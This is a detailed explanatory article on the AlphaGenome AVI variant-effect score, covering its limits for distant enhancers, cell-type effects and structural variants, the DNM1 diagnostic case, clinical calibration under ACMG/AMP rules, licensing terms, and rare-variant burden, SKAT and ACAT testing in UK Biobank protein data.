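Some effects disappear when the software summarises the predictions. In GenomicsxAI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, Alan Murphy, Alejandra Durán and Peter Koo tested AlphaGenome on thousands of regulatory variants with measured effects. Adding up predicted accessibility over 384 DNA letters instead of the usual 501 improved the results by 25%. They chose 384 to match the length of the DNA fragments in the experiments, so it may not be the best width for natural DNA. But the width clearly matters, and a single one is unlikely to suit every variant.

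False alarms also matter, because AVI is a ranking and each variant ranked too high pushes others down. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared AlphaGenome's predictions with reporter measurements for 166 variants. AlphaGenome predicted a large change in at least one type of measurement for 18 of the 29 variants that altered reporter activity (62%) and for 64 of the 137 that did not (47%). With so few variants, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The test was also crude, since a large predicted change of any kind counted as a predicted effect on the reporter.

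### Distant control regions

Models like AlphaGenome have long been weak at predicting how a distant enhancer affects a gene. Karollus and colleagues (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, found that the models of the time mostly ignored distant enhancers. Those models did better with promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

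The most direct test uses CRISPR to silence one candidate enhancer at a time in living cells and measures which genes change their expression. Most candidates have no detectable effect on a given gene. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* combined such experiments in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and confirmed links in 471 of the 10,356 pairs of DNA element and gene tested.

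Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on data from CRISPR experiments. It beat an earlier model, Borzoi, but both underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers. The test did not include AVI, and it does not show how well AlphaGenome ranks individual variants, because the experiments silenced whole enhancers, whereas an SNV changes only one letter of an enhancer.

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a preprint from outside DeepMind, compares AlphaGenome's predictions with other researchers' reporter-assay measurements for 20,549 single-letter variants (SNVs) in 15 promoters and enhancers. For each region, it divides the spread of the predicted effects on gene expression by the spread of the measured effects. A ratio below 1 means that the predictions vary less than the measured effects. The table shows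 seven of the regions.

| Gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation within the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *TCF7L2* | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio was 2.26 for regions within 500 letters of the gene's start and 0.10 for those more than 10,000 letters away. For example, suppose a variant halves a gene's expression, a change of −0.69 on AlphaGenome's logarithmic scale. If the model predicts a tenth of that change, the RNA-seq score is −0.07, a drop of only 7%.

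The comparison probably exaggerates the problem. In a reporter assay, the enhancer usually sits close to the marker gene, even if it is far from its own gene in the genome. AlphaGenome predicts the effect on the enhancer's own gene, which other enhancers may keep active. Even a perfect model could therefore predict smaller effects than the assay measures.

All five regions beyond 10,000 letters had rank correlations below 0.2. Shrinking every prediction in a region by the same factor would not explain this, because it would leave their order unchanged. The *SORT1* enhancer is the clearest case, since its measured effects varied about as much as those in the *TERT* promoter. Some of the disagreement may come from comparing predictions with the wrong cell type.

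Across all 15 of the preprint's regions combined, AlphaGenome's expression scores distinguished variants with a measured effect from the rest only slightly better than guessing (AUROC 0.56). Rescaling the scores within each region raised the AUROC to 0.59, but this improvement could be due to chance. Poor ranking within regions therefore seems to be at least as large a problem as the inconsistent scale between regions.

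AVI may do better than this, because it has nine other AlphaGenome inputs and both conservation measures. In the preprint's simulations, the spread of predicted effects on RNA fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100,000 letters away, while the spread for accessibility only halved. The accessibility inputs should therefore keep more of the signal from a distant enhancer. But none of the eighteen inputs measures the distance to the affected gene, so the AVI model cannot learn directly that a small predicted change in RNA means more when the gene is far away.

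### A laboratory test in a blood-group gene

The *RHD* gene determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive or Rh-negative. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AlphaGenome to search for non-coding variants that reduce *RHD* expression. They scored possible changes in and around the gene, then chose two rare SNVs to edit into K562 cells. AlphaGenome predicted a large drop in expression for one and a modest drop for the other.

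The SNV with the stronger prediction reduced the gene's RNA and the amount of RhD protein on the cell surface. The other SNV had a weaker effect, but the paper is inconsistent about how weak. Its results section reports a marked reduction in expression for both SNVs, while its discussion treats the lower-scoring one as having no meaningful effect.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Random guessing would put two variants in the right order half the time. The editing tool also changed nearby letters when it introduced the stronger SNV, so the drop may not be due to that SNV alone. Both SNVs are within about 40 letters of where the gene's RNA begins, so the experiment did not test distant regulation. It also could not reveal effects that AlphaGenome misses, because Liu and colleagues did not introduce any variants that AlphaGenome had predicted to be harmless.

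### Effects in one type of cell

The first AlphaGenome was trained mostly on data from cell lines and bulk samples, which mix all the cells in a piece of tissue. Suppose a cell type makes up 2% of a sample and a variant halves a gene's expression only in those cells. If all the cells normally express the gene equally, the total falls by 1%. Even a perfect prediction of the bulk measurement would give a score of about −0.01, which is easy to mistake for no effect.

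A variant may also act only at one stage of development or when a cell responds to an infection. If none of AlphaGenome's tracks covers that state, the effect can show up in the score only through tracks from similar cells. The review *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models of this kind still generalise inconsistently to new variants and cell contexts.

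DeepMind designed AlphaGenome 2 partly to address this. A user names a tissue, cell type or cell state, and the model adjusts its analysis of the DNA from its earliest layers onwards. Gayoso and colleagues added 3,977 tracks from single-cell studies to the model's training data. The model can also work from a sample of a researcher's own cells, inferring their state from their gene expression.

The AVI score was tested on single-cell eQTLs, which are variants associated with differences in a gene's expression within a particular type of cell. The task was to distinguish the variants that cause the difference from nearby variants inherited with them. In this test, AlphaGenome 2 doubled the recall of earlier models at 90% precision.

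In a hypothetical test with 1,000 causal variants, the older model might find 150 of them along with 17 false positives, and the new one might find 300 along with 33. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so a doubling means the older models missed at least half of the causal variants at this level of precision. The new model may still miss most of them. Because eQTL studies seldom detect the effects of rare variants, the result is only indirect evidence about rare disease.

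As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have rebuilt the Atlas or the AVI score with AlphaGenome 2. The new model came with its own scores for nearly 7 million variants, most of them common. That is less than 0.1% of the number in the Atlas. In its FAQs, Google DeepMind still recommends the first model for scoring a variant in all tissues at once.

A researcher who suspects an effect in one cell type can run AlphaGenome 2 on that variant, whatever its AVI score. Some of the model's tracks predict results for combinations of cell type and experiment that nobody has measured. DeepMind labels the least certain of these "exploratory" and advises users to treat them as hypotheses.

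### Variants without a score

The Atlas contains only SNVs, so it leaves out structural variants, which are large deletions, duplications and rearrangements, usually of 50 letters or more. For example, nearly all Rh-negative blood in people of European descent results from a deletion of the entire *RHD* gene, which is about 58,000 letters long, and the Atlas has no score for that deletion.

AlphaGenome can make predictions for an altered sequence of this kind, but Google DeepMind warns that it has not benchmarked these predictions for large structural variants. Kircher Lab offers a separate score for these variants, CADD-SV. Its scores are scaled separately for each type of structural variant, so a CADD-SV score of 20 is not comparable with an AVI score of 20.

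The Atlas covers only indels already seen in people, so a patient's indel may be missing from it. A researcher can run AlphaGenome on a missing indel to predict its molecular effects, but would also need the other eight inputs and the AVI model to get an AVI score. Indel predictions saved before 14 July 2026 may need recalculating, because DeepMind corrected a fault in AlphaGenome's indel scoring on that date.

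Software should mark these variants as unscored, because filling in a zero would put the deletion of a whole gene at the bottom of the list.

The score can also miss the combined effect of several variants, because each Atlas prediction adds only one variant to the reference sequence. For example, the triplet CGG codes for the amino acid arginine. Changing the first letter to T gives TGG, which codes for a different amino acid, and changing the last letter to A gives CGA, which still codes for arginine. If both changes are on the same copy of the chromosome, the triplet becomes TGA, a stop signal, but neither SNV's AVI score reflects this.

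The opposite can happen with indels, because inserting a letter shortly after a one-letter deletion restores the reading frame. Each indel could score highly alone even though the pair changes only a few amino acids.

Regulatory variants can also interact. An enhancer with two binding sites for the same transcription factor might keep working if it loses one, but not if it loses both. Researchers can put both changes into one sequence and run AlphaGenome on it if they know the variants are on the same copy of the chromosome. It is unclear how far to trust the result. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) lists combined effects within one person's genome among the model's important limitations.

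### What a low score means

A low AVI score means that a variant's inputs resemble those of common variants. This can happen because the variant is harmless, because AlphaGenome missed its effect, or because the inputs don't measure that kind of effect, such as a change in how efficiently the cell translates the RNA. The training labels can also lower the scores of variants that cause late-onset or recessive diseases.

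How much a low score should count depends on the other evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of disease-causing variants score 20 or more, compared with 1% of harmless ones. If a variant is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, a score below 20 reduces its chance of being the cause from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300, so it makes sense to test other candidates first.

Now suppose that another variant already has a 40% chance of being the cause, because it lies near the right gene and every affected relative carries it. With a score below 20, its chance becomes:

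(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.99) ≈ 17%

That is still far too high to discard the variant. If it probably acts in a particular tissue, the unmerged predictions for that tissue are worth checking.

A variant can also get a low score because it was looked up at the wrong position. *TERT* C228T, a well-known cancer mutation, is at position 1,295,228 of chromosome 5 in the older reference genome, hg19, but at 1,295,113 in hg38, which the Atlas uses. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration*, a preprint, reports that AlphaGenome's programming interface returned a score for the old position without an error message, even though the reference letter did not match. Anyone who adds AVI scores to a list of variants by position alone risks the same mistake.

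## From a ranked list to a laboratory test

To learn what a variant does in a patient's cells, a researcher has to pick one from the ranked list and design an experiment that could prove the prediction wrong. Laura Covill, who looks for the causes of unexplained rare diseases at the Broad Institute, describes her approach in 第一财经's *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病* (2026). She first uses AVI scores to prioritize millions of variants, then examines the Atlas's charts of predicted effects for particular ones.

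### Narrowing the list

Researchers usually start by removing variants that are too common to cause the patient's disease. Comparing the patient's DNA with the parents' can then shorten the list a great deal. If a child has a severe dominant disease and both parents are healthy, the cause may be a new mutation, and a child typically has only about 70 new SNVs in the whole genome.

In a recessive disease, researchers look for damage to both copies of a gene. *Diagnostic Yield of Genome Sequencing in an Iranian Exome‐Negative Autosomal‐Recessive Intellectual Disability Cohort* describes a family in which three people had severe intellectual disability and seizures. Each had two copies of a variant located 519 letters inside an intron of the gene *ATP8A2*, and each parent had one copy. Earlier tests had missed the variant because they read mainly coding DNA.

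The two copies of a gene can also carry different variants. The patient in *Expanding the Genomic Spectrum of NHLRC2-Associated FINCA Disease* inherited a coding variant from the father and one 6,863 letters inside an intron from the mother. AVI scores each variant alone, so one of them may rank well below the other. After finding one damaging variant in a likely gene, a researcher should check the other copy for variants, including those with modest scores.

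The next filter keeps variants that could affect genes known to cause the patient's symptoms. For non-coding variants, the nearest gene is only a first guess at which gene is affected. AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores cover every gene in range and may point to a different one. These scores are unreliable for distant enhancers.

The order of these filters doesn't affect the final list if the cut-offs are fixed. It does matter if the researcher keeps a fixed number of top-ranked variants, because variants in irrelevant genes can take up places on the list. Keeping 50 variants is often not enough to include the causal one. In previously solved cases, according to Kahn, AVI placed the causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD.

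A strong clinical match can also justify testing a variant with low scores. *Case Report* describes a patient with recurrent atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a disease of the blood and kidneys. She had a variant five letters from an exon of *CD46*, a gene linked to the disease. Its SpliceAI score was 0.11, below the lowest usual cut-off of 0.2, and its CADD score of 7.9 put it only in the top 16% of possible SNVs. Her doctors still tested the gene's RNA and protein because the variant was rare and she had two copies of it.

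### Turning a score into a testable prediction

For each remaining variant, the researcher can use the feature attributions to decide which predictions to check first. If splicing contributes most to the score, the researcher looks at the splicing predictions for the tissue that the disease affects. The aim is to replace "high impact" with a specific, measurable claim, such as "this variant halves the RNA from this gene in the liver".

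One of Zitnik Lab's tools lists all the types of score and shows which ones have a sign. The lookup tool returns the twenty results with the largest effects, so the relevant tissue may be missing. In that case, a researcher can run the AlphaGenome model and restrict the output to that tissue. Another tool runs the model on every SNV in a stretch of up to 500 letters. If changes at several neighbouring positions have similar predicted effects, the variant may be disrupting a motif, and the Atlas's motif catalogue may show which one.

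It also helps to make the prediction for the same cells the experiment will use. Liu and colleagues did this in their *RHD* study, using only AlphaGenome's predictions for K562 cells, which express the gene.

### Matching the test to the mechanism

Different predicted effects call for different experiments, as the table shows.

| Predicted effect | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new or lost splice site | RNA sequencing or RT-PCR on the patient's cells | Available cells may not use that part of the gene |
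| A new or lost splice site, with no suitable tissue available | Minigene | Leaves out most of the gene |
| A stronger or weaker promoter or enhancer | Reporter assay | Does not show which gene the DNA controls |
| More or less RNA from a particular gene | Genome editing, then RNA measurement | Difficult in many types of cell |
| Gain or loss of transcription-factor binding | ChIP-seq or ChIP-nexus | Does not show whether gene expression changes |
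| Opening or closing of chromatin | ATAC-seq on edited cells | Does not show whether gene expression changes |
| A damaged protein | Test of the protein's function | Requires knowing what the protein does |

RT-PCR copies RNA into DNA and amplifies the stretch between two chosen points, so an extra or missing piece changes the length of the product. *Stepwise genetic testing strategy identified pathogenic variants in 10 Chinese duchenne muscular dystrophy patients* describes a patient whose variant was tested this way. The variant was 287 letters from the nearest exon of *DMD*, the gene that is faulty in this muscle disease. ClinVar listed it as uncertain, but SpliceAI predicted a new splice site three letters away. RT-PCR then showed that cells were keeping a piece of the intron, which cuts the protein short.

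RNA sequencing can also reveal effects that a single score does not describe. In *paRDal*, a variant deep in an intron of the cancer-risk gene *ATM* had a high SpliceAI score. The patient's RNA contained several abnormal products, some with an extra exon and others with a lengthened one. Among the RNA fragments that retained the intron, 86% carried the variant, compared with 40% of the patient's DNA fragments. The abnormal RNA therefore came mainly from the altered copy of the gene, as expected if the variant is responsible.

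If researchers can't get a sample of the relevant tissue, they can build a minigene, a short artificial gene containing the exon in question and some surrounding DNA. They put versions with and without the variant into cells and compare the RNA. The result can be misleading if those cells lack the proteins that control splicing in the patient's tissue.

Researchers testing a regulatory variant often choose between a reporter assay and genome editing. A reporter assay can show that a variant weakens an enhancer, but it measures a marker gene rather than the gene the enhancer normally controls. If AlphaGenome predicts a change in the expression of a gene 50,000 letters away, researchers need to edit the variant into its natural position and measure that gene's RNA. They also need unedited cells for comparison, and preferably cells with a nearby edit that AlphaGenome predicts to be harmless,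 because the editing procedure itself could be responsible for the result.

To test predicted transcription-factor motifs, the Atlas team used ChIP-nexus, which maps precisely where a protein touches DNA. According to Switzerland Omics, the team tested three transcription factors and saw binding at the predicted motifs, including some that differed between cell types. This supports the motif predictions in general, but to test a particular patient's variant, a researcher would still need to compare binding with and without it.

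### The *DNM1* case

The best-known use of AVI so far involved a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs brain development or function. Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute were re-examining unsolved cases with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained genetic disorders. AVI led them to a variant in *DNM1*, a gene that is important for connections between brain cells and has a well-established link to this kind of epilepsy.

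Kahn reports that splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted a false splice site in a version of the gene's RNA that occurs only in the brain. Using that site would add 13 amino acids to the protein.

The thirteen amino acids added to the *DNM1* protein correspond to 39 letters of RNA. Because 39 is a multiple of three, the cell still reads the rest of the gene in the correct triplets and makes a longer protein. *Advances in PMP22 sequence variant-associated hereditary neuropathy with liability to pressure palsies* describes a variant in the nerve-disease gene *PMP22* that adds 97 letters, which shifts the triplets and introduces an early stop signal. That damage is easier to recognise. For *DNM1*, a researcher also needs a reason to think that the longer protein works badly.

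Earlier RNA sequencing of the patient's blood had been inconclusive because blood cells barely express the affected segment. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy of the gene has the variant and half of the RNA from that copy uses the false site, so a quarter of all the gene's RNA is abnormal. If a blood sample yields only two RNA fragments from the segment, there is a 56% chance (0.75²) that neither is abnormal. With 20 fragments from brain tissue, the chance that none is abnormal would be 0.3%.

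To test the prediction, the researchers screened 796 variants across 265 letters instead of testing only the patient's variant. In this screen, the splicing experiment mentioned earlier, they measured how often five cell lines used the alternative splice site when carrying each variant. A stretch of that length has 795 possible SNVs, so the screen probably included nearly all of them. The screen confirmed the prediction, and Google DeepMind says it also found nearby variants with similar effects. The classification of the patient's variant then changed to likely pathogenic.

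Measuring so many variants also let the researchers compare prediction tools. Switzerland Omics gives the AUPRCs:

| Prediction | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome's merged splicing score | 0.943 |
| AVI's splicing attribution | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

All four tools did very well, unless most variants in the screen affected splicing, in which case even a random ranking would have a high AUPRC. The largest difference between the tools is 0.004, which is too small to show from a single short region that one is better than another.

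### How much AVI contributed

The screen provides no evidence that AVI improved the splicing prediction. AVI's splicing attribution performed exactly as well as AlphaGenome's splicing score, which is probably the input it is based on. The comparison also did not test the full AVI score.

AVI probably helped most by bringing the variant to the researchers' attention. Because AVI ranks splicing variants together with protein-altering and regulatory ones, they did not have to decide in advance to look for a splicing defect. AlphaGenome's tissue predictions then offered an explanation for the unhelpful blood test. SpliceAI might have flagged the same variant, but its standard scores do not distinguish between tissues, so they would not have explained why the blood result was unreliable.

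A fair test would run SpliceAI and CADD on the same patient's variants with the same filters and compare the variant's rank in each list. Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor Kahn gives the variant's AVI score or its rank among the patient's candidates. It is also unclear how many unsolved cases the team re-examined. One solved case out of three would be impressive, but one out of 300 would suggest that AVI rarely helps with cases that other methods failed to solve.

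Covill and O'Donnell-Luria also co-authored the Atlas preprint, according to the citation in Google DeepMind's FAQs. The case is therefore not an independent test of AVI, and the team had an incentive to publish its most successful example. The shared authorship does not make the splicing measurements less credible.

Google DeepMind's launch post says that AVI provided "crucial supporting evidence" in the case, which seems reasonable. Agentpedia's guide goes further, saying the case "was solved with a browser, not a compute cluster". That leaves out the laboratory work, which the guide elsewhere acknowledges was necessary.

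### How predictions count in a diagnosis

Clinical laboratories in many countries classify variants with rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published in 2015. Laboratories assign each piece of evidence a strength, then combine the evidence to place the variant in one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Computer predictions can count as evidence that a variant is pathogenic, under criterion PP3, or benign, under BP4.

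PP3 was originally only "supporting" evidence, the weakest level, and a laboratory can use it only once per variant, however many programs agree. In a widely used statistical version of the rules, one piece of supporting evidence can do little to change a classification. Each variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

| Strength of evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance of being pathogenic, starting from 10% |
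|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 350 | 97% |

A variant is classed as "likely pathogenic" if it has at least a 90% chance of being pathogenic, so a supporting prediction alone is far from enough. One strong and one moderate piece of evidence are just enough, since they multiply the odds by 18.7 × 4.33, or about 81, raising them from 1:9 to 9:1.

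A variant can be strongly predicted to cause damage and still be classed as uncertain. *Biallelic DAW1 variants reveal a tissue-specific role in heterotaxy without primary ciliary dyskinesia* describes one that changes the first letter of an intron in *DAW1*. SpliceAI gave it a score of 0.95 out of 1 for destroying the splice site, but software that applies the ACMG/AMP rules classed it as uncertain because it had counted only the variant's rarity as evidence.

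Family studies can provide evidence that predictions cannot. Of the nine known carriers of the *PMP22* variant, seven had one copy and a typical form of the nerve disease, while two brothers had two copies and a much more severe form. The review of *PMP22* variants still warns that finding a rare intronic variant is not enough by itself, and cites the RNA evidence that this one disrupts splicing.

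Once a laboratory has measured a splicing defect in the right tissue, the splicing prediction adds almost nothing, because the measurement is more direct evidence of the same effect.

### What calibration would require

PP3 can count for more than supporting evidence if researchers have calibrated the tool. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration* describes how they did this for missense predictors. They used ClinVar variants to convert scores into likelihood ratios, then matched the ratios to the ACMG/AMP levels of strength. For a given range of scores:

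likelihood ratio = share of pathogenic variants in the range / share of benign variants in the range

Suppose 60 of 200 pathogenic intronic variants and 40 of 2,000 benign ones have AVI scores between 25 and 30. The shares are 30% and 2%, so the ratio is 15. A score in this range would be moderate evidence that an intronic variant is pathogenic, because the ratio lies between 4.33 and 18.7.

The same scores could provide stronger or weaker evidence in another class of variant. If 3 of 50 pathogenic variants in the 5′ UTR fall in the range, compared with 30 of 1,000 benign ones, the ratio is only 2, which is too low even for supporting evidence. If two more of the 50 pathogenic variants fell in the range, the ratio would be 3.3. Each class therefore needs its own fairly large set of variants for calibration, but ClinVar has few pathogenic variants in the UTRs. The benign variants must also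 be as rare as the pathogenic ones, and the classifications must not have depended on the same predictions.

As of early December 2026, AVI does not appear to have a calibration of this kind. In September 2025, a year before AVI's release, a user on the AlphaGenome forum asked which cut-off to use for PP3. A member of DeepMind's team replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff," and added that calibration might differ between classes of variant and types of prediction.

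*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration* argues that no single cut-off works for AlphaGenome's expression scores, because their scale differs between nearby and distant variants. Ranking raw AVI scores would not correct such a mismatch, since the variants would stay in the same order. Separate calibrations for promoters and distant enhancers might help, but researchers would need many more regulatory variants with known clinical effects.

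### Ways to get the scores

A researcher with one or two variants can use the Atlas website, which requires no programming. Larger projects have other options:

| Route | Best suited to | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas website | Looking up individual variants and viewing charts | Impractical for a whole genome |
| AlphaGenome API | Automated lookups and new predictions, including for indels | Needs a personal key and some programming |
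| Download files | Scoring all of a patient's SNVs | Very large, and without the predictions for each tissue |
| Google Antigravity | Having an AI agent look up variants and interpret the results | The user has to check the agent's work |

The API (a programming interface) limits how fast users can send requests. According to Agentpedia, the API's documentation recommends it for thousands of predictions but not millions. The download files suit whole genomes better, and they let a hospital research group add scores to patient data on its own computers instead of sending the variants to Google. The group must first convert any hg19 coordinates to hg38. Google DeepMind's FAQs recommend a free program called LiftOver for this.

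Ewan Birney, who directs EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, told Kahn that the institute is working to add AVI to the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor. Many laboratories already run this program on every genome they sequence, so they could then see AVI scores without changing their procedures.

### Who may use them

The non-commercial restriction in the Google DeepMind FAQs covers direct API outputs as well as Atlas scores. Under Google's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies and individuals may use the API for non-commercial work, and journalists may use it too. Companies may not use it, even for non-commercial projects. Academics may publish the outputs if they include a notice of the restrictions, but they may not share them privately with a company.

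The API terms date from June 2025, before the Atlas existed. They forbid using outputs to train models similar to AlphaGenome, whereas the newer FAQs forbid using them to train any machine-learning model. It is unclear whether this rules out fitting a calibration curve to AVI scores, so it would be best to ask Google before attempting an independent calibration.

The ban on clinical use affects diagnostic laboratories most. Even if AVI were perfectly calibrated, a laboratory could not count it as PP3 evidence in a patient's report under the current terms. Researchers can use the score to find a candidate, as in the *DNM1* case, but the diagnosis must be based on other evidence, such as a laboratory test and the family's history.

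Companies need a separate licence. At the launch, Google DeepMind said commercial access to the Atlas through Google Cloud would come "soon". Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president for research, told reporters that even Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, would need a commercial licence. The FAQs direct companies to Google Cloud for the AlphaGenome model but do not mention a commercial version of the AVI table.

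AlphaGenome's source code is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*. That licence does not automatically cover the data that the code produces. The AVI download consists of Atlas scores, and the FAQs make no exception for downloaded files, so the non-commercial restriction should apply to the download too. A company that finds a copy of the table with a more permissive licence should get written confirmation from Google before using it.

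## Grouping rare variants in population studies

The AVI score can also help researchers choose which rare variants to group in population studies. In these studies, researchers look for variants whose carriers have an unusually high or low value of some trait, such as the amount of a protein in the blood. Few people carry any one rare variant, so researchers pool many rare variants and test them together.

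### Why one rare variant is seldom enough

Suppose researchers measure a blood protein in 54,189 people and compare carriers of a variant with everyone else. They express the difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the protein normally varies between people. With few carriers, the average depends heavily on who they happen to be. For a variant with frequency *f* in *N* people, the typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is roughly:

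standard error ≈ 1 / √[2*Nf*(1 − *f*)]

The 2 is there because each person has two copies of most chromosomes.

The threshold for significance must also be very strict, because researchers test so many variants that some will show large differences by chance. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis identifies rare, large-effect noncoding variants and regulatory regions* (Hawkes, Chundru and colleagues, 2025) required a P value below 2.95 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a single variant. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the variant has no effect. An estimated effect must be at least about 6.3 times its standard error to meet this threshold.

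| Variant frequency | Expected copies in 54,189 people | Effect needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,838 | 0.06 SD |
| 1% | 1,084 | 0.19 SD |
| 0.1% | 108 | 0.6 SD |
| 0.01% | 11 | 1.9 SD |
| One copy in the whole study | 1 | 6.3 SD |

Few variants change a protein by 1.9 SD. The rare non-coding variants that Hawkes and colleagues detected had an average effect of 1.15 SD, and the true average for rare variants must be lower, since weaker effects are easier to miss. A study of coding DNA, *Systematic single-variant and gene-based association testing of thousands of phenotypes*, likewise found that discovering associations depends closely on variant frequency.

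### How pooling helps, and how harmless variants spoil it

An aggregate test assesses whether a group of rare variants is jointly associated with a trait. The simplest kind, a burden test, counts how many of the group's variants each person carries and checks whether people with higher counts have higher or lower values of the trait. In *Rare variant contribution to human disease in 281,104 UK Biobank exomes*, 83% of the associations between genes and diseases found by pooling variants were undetectable when the researchers tested variants one at a time.

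That study covered coding DNA, where a gene is a natural group and researchers can choose, for example, only the variants that create early stop signals. There is no such obvious choice in non-coding DNA, where a regulatory region may contain hundreds of rare variants, most of which do nothing.

In the following invented example, each variant has ten carriers, and each functional variant lowers the level of a protein by 1 SD on average. The P values assume that the carriers' measurements match these averages exactly.

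| Group | Carriers | Average effect | Standard error | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 functional variant | 10 | −1.0 SD | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| 4 functional variants | 40 | −1.0 SD | 0.16 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 functional and 6 harmless variants | 100 | −0.4 SD | 0.10 | 0.00006 |
| 4 functional and 36 harmless variants | 400 | −0.1 SD | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tested together, the four functional variants have a p-value well below 8.71 × 10⁻⁹, the threshold that Hawkes and colleagues used for groups. Adding 36 harmless variants reduces the standard error but reduces the average effect much more, so the association almost disappears.

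A filter that removes the harmless variants would recover the association, but only if it keeps all four functional ones. If it dropped one, the P value for the remaining three would be 4 × 10⁻⁸, which misses the threshold.

### Burden tests, SKAT and ACAT

A burden test works best when most of the variants affect the trait in the same direction. If half of them raise the level of a protein and half lower it by the same amount, the average effect is zero. SKAT (the sequence kernel association test) avoids this by measuring the evidence for each variant separately, squaring it and adding up the squares, so an increase and a decrease of the same size count equally.

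Rare variants in the same non-coding region can have opposite effects. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found an association between height and rare variants in the 5′ UTR of the gene *FGF18*. The estimated effects of eight of these variants ranged from 6.7 cm taller to 2.9 cm shorter. In the 2025 protein study, 86% of the rare coding variants with detectable effects lowered protein levels, compared with 65% of the non-coding ones. An AVI filter probably cannot separate variants with opposite effects, because some of the score's inputs record only the size of a predicted change.

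ACAT (the aggregated Cauchy association test) suits groups in which only a few variants matter. The version called ACAT-V combines the P values of individual variants. In its basic form, with equal weights, the calculation is:

*T* = average of tan[(0.5 − *pᵢ*)π]

combined P = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

Very small P values dominate the average. If one variant has a P value of 10⁻⁶ and nine harmless variants have 0.5, the combined P value is 10⁻⁵, only ten times larger than the smallest. A burden test on the same ten variants would give about 0.12 if they had equal numbers of carriers and the estimated effects of the harmless ones cancelled out.

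But ACAT-V gains little from many modest effects. For the four functional variants in the table, each with a P value of 0.002, this basic version also gives 0.002, while the burden test gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Researchers rarely know in advance which test will suit their data, so they often use ACAT-O, which combines the P values of the different tests into one.

### The UK Biobank protein study

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter who led the two earlier studies, tried the Atlas on data from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people. According to Switzerland Omics, the analysis covered 2,028 blood proteins in up to 54,189 participants and used variants with a frequency below 0.1%. It started with conventional groups of non-coding variants, kept only the variants in the top 1% by AVI or by one of AlphaGenome's own predictions, and then applied the usual burden, SKAT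 and ACAT tests to the filtered groups. In the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, Hawkes compares the filtering to shrinking a haystack to make the needle easier to find.

In the 2025 study, for example, Hawkes and colleagues used conventional groups, based on variants' positions in or near a gene, known regulatory regions, and overlapping windows of 2,000 letters. For each protein, they considered only variants within a million letters of the gene that codes for it. They also adjusted for common variants and for coding variants in that gene, so that they would not attribute an effect to a non-coding group when it came from a nearby change to the protein.

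The most fully reported result from the Atlas analysis concerns a region just upstream of *PLA2G7*, which encodes a blood enzyme that Google DeepMind describes as linked to ageing. The table also includes JARVIS, an older score that estimates how poorly a stretch of non-coding DNA tolerates variation.

| Filter | Variants in the group | Test | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
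| JARVIS | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

The unfiltered group missed the study's significance threshold. After AVI cut the group to four variants, the P value was more than 60,000 times smaller. The change to a plain burden test also suggests that the AVI filter removed much of the noise, because that test does well only when most variants in the group have an effect and act in the same direction.

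The estimated effect of the four variants was −1.73 SD, enough to move a person with an average level of the protein to about the lowest 4% of the population. An effect of this size with this P value implies a standard error of about 0.23, and therefore fewer than 20 carriers among the 54,189 participants. If the carriers were evenly divided among the variants, each variant alone would have a P value of around 0.0002, which is far from significant.

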